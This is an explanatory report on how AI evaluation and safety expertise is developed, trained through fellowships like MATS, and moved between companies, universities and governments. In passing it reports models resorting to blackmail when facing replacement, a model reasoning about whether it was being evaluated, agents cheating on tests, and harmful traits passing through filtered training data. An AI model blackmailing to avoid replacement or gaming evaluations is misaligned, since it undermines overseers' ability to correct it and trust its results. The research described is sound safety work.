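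Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always settle the matter either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, once found a model reasoning in detail about how its answers might be scored. The model referred to both an evaluation and training, so the researchers could not tell which one it thought it was in. Testers can search for such remarks, but they still have to judge whether the remarks affected the result.

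### Deciding what to report

Developers describe their tests in system cards, which report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports, including system cards and reports by outside testers. Only seven specified what access, computing power or time the testers had. Three gave details of how an organisation selected testers or of possible conflicts of interest, and those details mostly concerned people who took the tests for comparison. Completeness varied even within a company, with four Google documents scoring between 0.56 and 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

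Staufer and colleagues assessed how much the reports disclosed, not how well the evaluators had done the tests. Three of the ten experts they interviewed described judging evaluators informally by their work and reputation, much as American aviation regulators judge engineers. Readers who don't know the evaluators can judge them only by the report.

Academic papers often omit basic settings as well. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 21.2% of full papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of the test. Both details are relational knowledge, which an editor could recover with a checklist.

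Good reporting of test results does not prevent others from citing them selectively. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day the model launched, but OpenAI cited the 99.9% score when it declared that an era of human-level AI had begun, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Testers may also not have the final say over what they publish. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

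### Getting the same result twice

A model's score can change even when its skill hasn't, because the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet model five times on each of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. A second set of runs, on 50 of the same tasks, had mixed results on 46% of them, compared with 25.3% of all 87 tasks in the first set. The model and settings were the same in both sets, though the choice of tasks may explain some of the difference.

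*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes a study of 60,000 attempts by coding agents. The share of tasks an agent solved at least once was up to 24.9 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time. When testing for dangerous abilities, the share solved at least once usually matters more, since an attacker can keep trying. The share solved every time is more useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on an agent at work.

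Variation between runs makes it harder to credit testers for raising a score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), researchers repeatedly ran three coding agents on one machine-learning task, then moved them to a larger model. The improvement was about as large as the ordinary variation between two runs. A tester who tries a new prompt once and sees a similar gain has learned very little. Such variation is unlikely to explain the ARC-AGI-3 gains, because they were large and the adapted setup did better at all six effort levels.

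Repeating a test with the same software also doesn't show whether another team would set it up the same way. METR suggested in 2024 that a second team should try to improve on the first team's score. OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 was a check of this kind. It tripled the score, but OpenAI had built the model and wanted it to do well. OpenAI also gave METR a written guide to setting up the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol. A guide like this could make a developer's relational knowledge explicit, if the developer knows which settings outsiders are likely to get wrong.

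### What software has made routine

Some of these skills have become routine because developers built them into software, much as manufacturers once built know-how into the TEA laser. UK AISI's free program Inspect runs tests and keeps organised records. Its companion, Inspect Scout, searches transcripts for refusals, errors and other patterns. Testers at NIST, the American standards agency, helped shape its features. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* introduced a similar tool, Docent, which can find broken tasks and faults in a harness. METR has released its own platform, Hawk, which at least one government unit uses, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

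NIST had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used AI reviewers to look for cheating. People still have to tell the reviewer what to look for and check its answers. UK AISI advises comparing a sample of those answers with human judgements, and using several people when the question is subjective, such as whether an answer was harmful. Testers therefore spend less time reading transcripts and more time defining what they mean by cheating or refusal.

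Shared software can also spread a mistake. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the testing program as something to test. An error in the part that marks answers is hard to notice because that part is supposed to detect errors. The researchers found a fault of this kind in a widely used benchmark. Anyone who ran the benchmark as intended could have inherited the fault, and comparing their matching results would not have revealed it.

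### How quickly the skills go out of date

Weapons designers lost some of their judgement after test explosions stopped. AI testers get plenty of practice, but on models that keep changing. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. Anyone who had learned to recognise the July model's typical mistakes would have needed to relearn much of that skill by the autumn.

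Test tasks also become too easy as models improve. The tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones. Creating new tasks takes a different skill from running old ones, because testers have to anticipate what a more capable model might do. Yet when Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports, none specified what changes would make its results obsolete.

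Elicitation techniques can lose their value within months. In 2024 METR advised testers to give models basic training in following instructions and using tools. In the institute's cyber test, some older models used 20 to 60% of their messages on unsolved puzzles to ask for help, tell the user what to do or call the task impossible. The two newest models hardly ever did this, so coaxing a model to continue had become less useful. But new model features also created new ways for testers to make mistakes. For example, testers now need to check whether the harness preserves a model's private reasoning, which earlier models didn't have.

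Some habits should last longer because they don't depend on a particular model. In its 2024 guidelines, METR tells testers to be suspicious if a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, because the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. Testers still need a current sense of what is normal, since later studies found that results can vary a good deal between runs when nothing is broken.

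## How newcomers to AI safety are trained

AI testers have to relearn part of their craft with each generation of models, and AI safety is taking in thousands of newcomers who have never practised it. Researchers usually enter through a fellowship, spending a few months on a project under a mentor. Fellowships are good at finding able people, and most of their alumni go on to work in the field. There is much less evidence that they teach assurance judgement, and people who developed that judgement in other industries often struggle to get into the field.

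### The routes in

Newcomers learn in four main ways, and many people combine them:

- Doctoral students may spend six years with one professor, and they get used to strangers criticising their work through peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports plenty of interest from students. But universities can't afford to train the most capable models, and developers keep those models closed to outsiders.
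- Fellows do a research project with an experienced mentor, at an independent programme or a company. In projects described by Anthropic, its fellows found that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when facing replacement.
- Students on taught courses learn the main arguments or the programming. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, and ARENA runs a machine-learning bootcamp.
- Some work can only be learned on the job. Engineers who build safety measures into a company's products have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside the leading AI companies, which mostly give it to engineers they already employ.

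### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is one of the best-known fellowships and unusually open about its results. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to an unsigned MATS analysis of application data (2026). A language model screened and scored the applications. About 600 people then applied to individual streams (research groups led by one or more mentors), and about 120 received offers.

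That is an acceptance rate of 5 to 6%, compared with 33% in summer 2022, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) reports that one unsuccessful applicant spent 22 hours on the forms and tests.

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares applying to streams with applying to doctoral supervisors. Applicants and streams rank each other, and MATS uses both rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer. Fellows in the winter 2027 cohort will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, with a stipend of $19,200 and free housing. They can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and to exchange messages between meetings. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get unstuck.

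A fellow gets at least 12 hours of a mentor's time in 480 hours of work. By comparison, the Glasgow physicists spent 90 hours in the laboratory with their Russian colleague in the week they finally matched Moscow's results. Fellows also learn from one another, and many mentors give more than the minimum. But in a weekly meeting, a fellow mostly hears the mentor's opinions and sees little of how the mentor works.

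Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply to stay for another 6 or 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply succeed. Even a fellow who stays the full extra year has only about 15 months of practice. Los Alamos allows 5 to 10 years for a weapons physicist to become productive, and aircraft designees typically have 15 to 20 years' experience.

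MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found, in a preliminary count, that about 80% of the fellows were still in AI safety. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

### What employers say newcomers lack

In May 2024 MATS published a study, based on 31 interviews, of what technical safety teams needed. It described three types of worker. Connectors create new lines of research, Iterators run experiments quickly within existing ones, and Amplifiers manage and support other people's work. Organisations mostly wanted Iterators, since one Connector could supply the ideas for a whole team.

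In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders for an update. Employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Teichman thought research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, scope them well and set priorities without constant guidance, was the most essential skill and perhaps the hardest to develop.

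After a three-month project, employers often could not tell whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. They trusted academic references much less than recommendations from researchers they knew, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because their referees may be excellent engineers whom nobody in AI safety has heard of.

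MATS has tried to test research taste directly. Its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which about 394 applicants for the summer 2026 cohort evaluated an imaginary research direction. Such a test might help a programme choose people with good taste, but it does not teach taste.

Teichman's update summarises impressions from interviews and is not a survey. MATS trains junior researchers, so it has an interest in finding that employers need them. The update's main conclusion is that the field is short of senior people to supervise juniors, which is more credible because it goes against that interest.

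### How fast the field can grow

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If each mentor took two fellows a year, the fellowships would need 1,000 to 1,250 mentors.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a field can grow too fast for its mentors to supervise everyone. Suppose each mentor trains two fellows a year, one fellow in five becomes a mentor four years later, and one mentor in ten leaves each year. Suppose also that the field has 100 mentors now and has been growing by 16% a year, so it had about 86 mentors last year and 56 four years ago. About 78 of last year's mentors have stayed. The 56 mentors of four years ago trained about 110 fellows, of whom 22 are now ready to mentor. That brings the total to 100, enough for each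 mentor to still take only two fellows. If the number of fellows grew faster than 16% a year, mentors would eventually have to take more than two each.

If the number of fellows grows faster than that, each mentor has to take on more. If it grows at an annual rate *g* and a fellow can mentor after *T* years, the number of fellows per mentor eventually settles at (*g* + 0.1) × (1 + *g*)^(*T* − 1) ÷ 0.2. The table shows how much this ratio depends on *T*.

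| Years before a fellow can mentor | Fastest growth that allows two fellows per mentor | Fellows per mentor if the intake grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% a year | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16% a year | 4.4 |
| 6 | 12% a year | 7.4 |

The calculation assumes that busier mentors teach just as well. If they don't, fewer fellows will become good enough to mentor, and the shortage will get worse.

The number of fellows per mentor in MATS's summer cohort fell from 4.4 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2026, while the cohort grew by about 40% a year. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS could add mentors this quickly because it recruits them from companies, government bodies and non-profits, and does not have to wait for its own fellows to gain experience. The field as a whole can keep doing this only while there are experienced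 researchers left to recruit.

MATS also turns mentors away. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. So good mentors may be scarce even though many people are willing to mentor, although MATS also had limited room for fellows.

### Training or selection

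A fellowship that accepts one applicant in twenty should have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, so their success is weak evidence that the training works. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field without the programme.

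Alumni credit MATS with helping them become known to employers as well as with improving their skills. Among 123 respondents to a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 named improved research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply.

Selection is imprecise. In the unsigned analysis of MATS applications, a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Everything in the applications together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The test may have failed to predict ratings partly because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, most of whom did well on it.

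Thomas-Walters proposes measuring a training programme's effect by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff. Because the scores are imprecise, the two groups should be about equally able, so if those admitted are much more likely to work in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. Programmes already have the scores, and most career outcomes are public. But cohorts are small, so several programmes would need to pool their data.

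Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to speed up careers. He also opposed a commenter's suggestion of allocating places at random, because mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to choose their fellows. That objection doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's design, which uses past records and wouldn't change anyone's admission. Other commenters pointed out that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and a comparison at the cutoff leaves them out. Thomas-Walters answered that those people were the most likely to succeed without the programme.

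The study would be worth doing, but it would measure fellows' careers, and a fellow can get a job in AI safety without having learned when to distrust a test result.

### Papers and assurance judgement

Research projects can teach part of assurance judgement. In another Anthropic project, fellows used a model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, provided both models shared a base model. A company that relied on filtering would need to reconsider that safeguard. The project gave fellows practice in finding out how a safeguard can fail, a skill that safety engineers need.

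Research taste differs from assurance judgement. Researchers can choose a promising question and leave the others to somebody else, but engineers responsible for a system's safety have to consider every serious hazard, including dull ones that wouldn't make a publishable paper. They also have to decide when the evidence is good enough, whereas a researcher can end a paper by recommending further work.

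Newcomers have good reason to concentrate on publishing papers. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of MATS fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to their career. Publications were also the most consistent signal across cohorts in the analysis of applications. A fellow who spent 12 weeks checking somebody else's test and found nothing wrong might have done useful safety work, but would have little to show an employer.

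Mentors' ratings would probably not reveal this gap. In the same analysis, their scores for different qualities rose and fell together, and one overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation. A mentor impressed by a fellow's paper may give high marks for everything else too.

A fellowship could measure assurance judgement more directly. It could show fellows transcripts of AI tests, some spoiled by a faulty setup, at the start and end of the programme and ask which scores they would trust. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could do the same exercise, which would help separate the effects of training from those of selection.

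### How shared beliefs reach newcomers

Newcomers also absorb the field's beliefs about what matters from web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A forecast that AI will surpass humans within two years makes a six-year doctorate look like a mistake. A prize for solving a problem suggests that the problem is important.

Newcomers learn this way even when applying for fellowships. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes reading many projects and treating each as a clue to what senior researchers consider promising.

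Newcomers who get into the field can easily join its community, because many of its researchers live and work in London or the San Francisco Bay Area and often know one another socially.

Transformer argues that this closeness lets a few ideas dominate. Much of the money comes from a small circle of donors, including Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field, complain that newcomers to AI safety "reinvent" existing methods. In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 52% of presentations involved interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The topic may have been this common because it was promising, or because mentors and funders happened to favour it.

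MATS seeks mentors with varied opinions, but it describes these as perspectives from within the field of "AI existential safety". Choosing mentors this way guards against one researcher's preferences better than against an assumption the whole field shares.

AI safety researchers had reasons to build their own institutions. Until recently, most academics dismissed their concerns as fringe, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT write their reviews. More peer review at machine-learning conferences would bring feedback from other machine-learning researchers, but from few safety engineers. The York researchers who spotted gaps in AI safety cases came from a different discipline, and newcomers might meet few such people unless a programme invites them.

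### How experienced outsiders fare

According to Żurek, employers often want someone with both long experience and a commitment to the field's aims, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who don't share those aims. She also thinks moving into AI safety from a senior business role can take an extraordinary amount of effort.

Some experienced applicants describe the hiring process as confusing. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another, with about 15 years in digital products, found that organisations couldn't say how they would use those skills. Interviewers sometimes ask which events an applicant has attended or listen for the field's vocabulary, which measures contact with the community more than competence.

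Employers have reason to be cautious, since people with impressive careers have sometimes done badly in work trials. Most of these applicants also came from technology, policy, law or operations, so their experiences may not be typical of safety engineers.

Safety engineers may have an even harder time proving their skill, because their best work may be an accident they prevented, and the records usually belong to a former employer. Someone who worked in public health for more than 20 years heard repeatedly that former government employees were too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. An engineer who insists on written requirements could easily get the same reaction, even though nobody on the Huygens mission had written down the requirement that mattered.

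Some new programmes are for experienced people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a paid Anthropic placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and the M3 fellowship for senior security professionals. Security specialists probably have an easier time than safety engineers, because AI companies already know they need them. Żurek cites an analysis in which nearly half of the companies' jobs on one large job board required security skills. A company is unlikely to advertise for a safety engineer if it doesn't know what one could add.

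Hiring experienced people does not guarantee that colleagues will learn from them. AI safety researchers have names for many of their habits, such as "steelmanning" (stating an opponent's argument in its strongest form), and can explain them in a short talk. An engineer's sense that a plan will fail once three departments have to carry it out is harder to explain. To help pass it on, researchers and engineers could read the same plan for shutting down a dangerous model, separately write down how they expect it to fail, and then compare answers.

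### What newcomers can learn by reading

Courses and written guides reach people fellowships have no room for. They work best for knowledge that is already explicit. An introductory course can teach the field's vocabulary and arguments, and programming exercises let learners check whether their code works. Employers told MATS that such technical training still matters. Written protocols and checklists from testers can supplement this training.

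Other skills can't be learned from reading alone. The employers also said that much of the knowledge needed for government work is tacit, such as when to raise a proposal and how to build relationships across parties, and they recommended mentorships and internships. Żurek similarly says that running fellowships and other programmes for the field takes knowledge that people can't get from reading groups.

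Guides to doing research have a similar limitation. A beginner may agree that a project should be important and manageable but still be unable to tell which projects are. Guides would be more useful if they described failed projects, including how long the researchers persisted and what made them stop. Readers could then compare their own doubts with those of someone more experienced.

There is little evidence of how well these courses work. BlueDot states that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of such a role or the number of graduates counted. Jamie Bernardi, who ran one of BlueDot's courses, noted that people enrol because they are already interested, so nobody can tell which of their later steps the course caused. Some graduates can't find a mentor or a job. Those who find a mentor should still benefit from the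 reading, because they can spend their weekly hour with the mentor on problems that no guide covers.

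## How job moves and confidentiality redistribute safety expertise

Fellowships bring beginners into AI safety, but many of the field's most experienced people developed their judgement inside a few companies. When they change jobs, they keep that judgement but lose access to the test records, unreleased models and colleagues it came from. Contracts also limit what they may tell their new colleagues. People outside these companies who have to check the most capable models therefore depend on former employees, who often can't explain everything they know.

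### From universities to companies

By 2019, 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, got these figures by linking the publications of 42,000 researchers to census records of their jobs. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who left stayed there over the next five years.

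Pay is one reason researchers move from universities to industry. In 2021 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities (both in 2015 dollars). Companies can also afford much larger experiments. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research.

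Companies recruit early in people's careers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that the share of new PhDs working in academia three years after graduating fell from 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. They also found that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference, compared with similar researchers whose papers were rejected, raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two. Publishing therefore helps companies find researchers, who may then publish less.

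The flow of new AI PhDs into industry may have stopped growing. In 2024, 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry and 31.59% into academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The report attributes all the growth in new PhDs since 2022 to academia, but also describes industry's share as flat. These statements are hard to reconcile, though neither suggests that industry's share is still growing.

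### What students and open research lose

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university, because both groups had been willing to change jobs. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents. The patent increase is large in percentage terms because academics get so few, and the chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Patents describe inventions publicly, but a company has little reason to patent the discovery that one of its tests was misleading.

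Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall in publishing, of 57%, five years after a move to a big firm, compared with people who took tenure-track jobs. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, but warn that researchers may publish unusually often just before a move to attract recruiters, which would exaggerate the fall.

The evidence is mixed on how moving to industry affects the quality of researchers' work. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that their work becomes less novel and less influential, but Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big firms produced more highly cited AI papers, while their work in other areas of computer science declined.

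Losing a professor also affects students, depending on when the professor leaves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities wholly or partly between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded companies. When unusually many tenured professors had left a university four to six years before a class graduated, about 5% fewer of its students founded AI companies, and those companies raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect.

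Students in the less affected classes had probably met the professor before the departure. Gofman and Jin think the other students missed specialised knowledge they would have acquired in person, even though courses and software were free online. They found no sign that the universities attracted weaker doctoral students afterwards, and no similar fall in the founding of other information-technology companies. Their explanation fits Collins's finding that people needed contact with someone who had built the laser. But founding a company is a very indirect measure of knowledge, and a student who doesn't found one may be doing excellent research.

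None of these studies measured safety judgement. Akcigit and colleagues counted only people who had published, so an engineer who has spent five years testing models without writing a paper doesn't appear. The six big firms in the other study don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The studies are good evidence that knowledge moved into companies, where outsiders can't easily get it, but they don't show how much of it concerned safety.

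### Out of companies, and between them

People also carry expertise out of companies. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded a non-profit that METR later split off from, and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who announced the UK institute's work on safety cases, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These moves gave governments and evaluators people who had trained advanced models.

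A person who leaves a company permanently will slowly lose touch with its current methods. A secondment, in which an employer lends somebody for a fixed period, keeps the two groups in contact, and the person returns better informed. A 1970 law lets American federal agencies borrow staff from universities and many non-profits for up to two years at a time, but it doesn't cover ordinary companies. This limits conflicts of interest but excludes the employers with the most current experience.

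Moves from older safety-critical industries are harder to find. Heidy Khlaaf assessed safety-critical software at Adelard, a London consultancy, before she wrote a hazard analysis of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex with OpenAI staff in 2022. She later joined the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises AI companies. Nobody seems to publish a count of how many engineers have made this kind of move.

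Other safety researchers have left to start companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became both a rival and a common destination for people who left OpenAI later. New companies can also lose staff quickly. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and had lost several founding researchers by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

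### What became of OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's existing computing resources and gave it four years to do this work. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

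Its best-known experiment imitated the problem of a weak supervisor by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which makes many mistakes. GPT-4 did not simply copy the mistakes. With one change to the training method, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, though the method worked much less well for training a chatbot on human preferences. The team published the paper and code in December 2023, so anyone could build on the idea after the team disbanded.

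| Team member | What they did next |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue work on the same problems |
| Ilya Sutskever | Founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product before superintelligence |
| William Saunders | Left in February 2024 and later testified to the US Senate about OpenAI's safety practices |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Lost his job in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed, and later founded an investment fund |
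| Bowen Baker | Stayed at OpenAI and studied how to detect misbehaviour by monitoring a model's reasoning |
| Leo Gao | Stayed at OpenAI and continued research on interpretability |

Work therefore continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which now each had people who had learned from the same project. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over OpenAI's alignment research, but he too left for Anthropic three months later. OpenAI no longer had a single group with one agenda and a claim on the company's computers. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Neither the team's published method nor the skill of the people who stayed could solve that shortage.

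OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson called the change routine and said the six or seven members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, announced his departure in July as OpenAI merged safety with research.

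The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) found that the two accounts largely agree on the new arrangement. Separate senior staff are responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says they report to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain, as does the lead for AI self-improvement. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

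A count of departures would miss most of what could go wrong. People who used to argue about every danger together may now meet only specialists in their own subject, and they could lose the transactional knowledge that Sims thought weapons designers and engineers had lost. The new arrangement could also help, because a safety researcher who sits with the people training a model will hear about changes sooner. FAA engineers would have benefited from such contact while Boeing was changing MCAS. The arrangement should work better if Jain's staff still review one another's hardest cases.

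### What people may say after they move

California law makes most non-compete agreements void, so a tester can leave one San Francisco company on Friday and start at a rival on Monday. Trade-secret law still forbids her to take test results or describe an unreleased training method, but it generally lets her use the skill she has gained, which includes most tacit knowledge. She can still sense when a score looks wrong, but she can't show her new colleagues the transcripts she learned this from, so they have to take her warning on trust or repeat the work.

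Britain allows more restrictions on job moves. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff not to join a competitor for up to a year. Testing skills can go out of date within months, so staff who spend a year away from current models lose some of their expertise before they can take it to a competitor.

Non-disparagement terms forbid criticism. Somebody bound by them could still explain how a test works, but might not dare to say that managers ignored its results. Regulators who judge engineers by reputation depend on such remarks. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such terms for life or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, had refused. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anybody's shares and released most former employees from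 the terms.

Current employees face publication review. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than accuracy. The employee said the review affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on work the company may not release. Publication counts cannot show how common this is, because they do not include papers that were never written.

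Even people inside a company can find it hard to tell what they may share with outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

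Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the material. But even if the firings were justified, other employees may now say less to outside evaluators unless OpenAI explains exactly which communications broke its rules. The three researchers feared that employees would also become less willing to disagree openly inside the company.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A stolen model could give a hostile government or criminal group abilities that the developer had kept behind safeguards. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack also gives attackers instructions. Publishing test questions spoils the test if later models learn the answers in training. Companies would also have less reason to pay for expensive research if rivals could copy it immediately.

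Keeping tacit knowledge secret can even be useful. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons were harder to copy because designers' judgement wasn't in any document. Skill at elicitation is similarly sensitive, since safety testers and malicious users both want it. There is a strong case for teaching it in person to vetted people instead of writing it down for everybody.

These reasons justify secrecy about methods and weights more than secrecy about failures. If a company disclosed that its monitoring program had stopped working when the logs grew too long, the disclosure would help another company's safety team and, once the fault was fixed, give an attacker very little. When an AI company is as guarded about a failed safeguard as the laser builders were about their methods, its rivals have to discover the failure themselves, perhaps after release.

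AI developers are disclosing less about their models, even basic facts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others no longer reveal the training code, number of parameters or size of the training data for several of their largest systems, according to United Nations University. Fudan University reports that average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Researchers who don't know how a model was made have more trouble working out why a safeguard failed, or whether their own would fail too, though a company could withhold a detail such as a model's size and still be open about its safety tests.

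Unreleased models create the largest gap. Outsiders can study a public model even if they can't see inside it, but they can study a model used only within a company only if the company invites them. Access also varies among a company's own staff, and some told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Even among people who work on safety, therefore, only a small minority may know how the strongest models behave.

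### How rivals in other industries share lessons

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew descended too early because they and the controllers understood an approach clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

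The FAA set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts can phone the person for more detail, then remove names and other identifying facts before they publish the report. The FAA generally doesn't penalise somebody for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA was a good choice because it knew aviation well and had no power to punish anyone. Since reporting is voluntary, the database can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs.

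American nuclear power companies went further after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Operators there had misread the signs of a stuck-open valve. The same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and an engineer at the company that built both reactors had written memos about it, but the lesson never reached the operators. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. It inspects plants with the help of experienced staff on loan from other companies, and gives its detailed findings to the plant rather than the public. The visiting engineers take what they learn back to their own companies.

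This arrangement works partly because most nuclear operators don't compete for the same customers, and a serious accident at one plant could close them all. AI companies compete directly for customers, investors and staff. They share some of the danger, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules on everyone. But a company that admits a fault may lose business to a rival that keeps quiet about the same fault.

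AI companies have nevertheless begun to share some lessons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an agreement in 2025 under which members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Each company's testers tried their methods on a model they had not trained. A California law passed the same year requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and requires the state's emergency office to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

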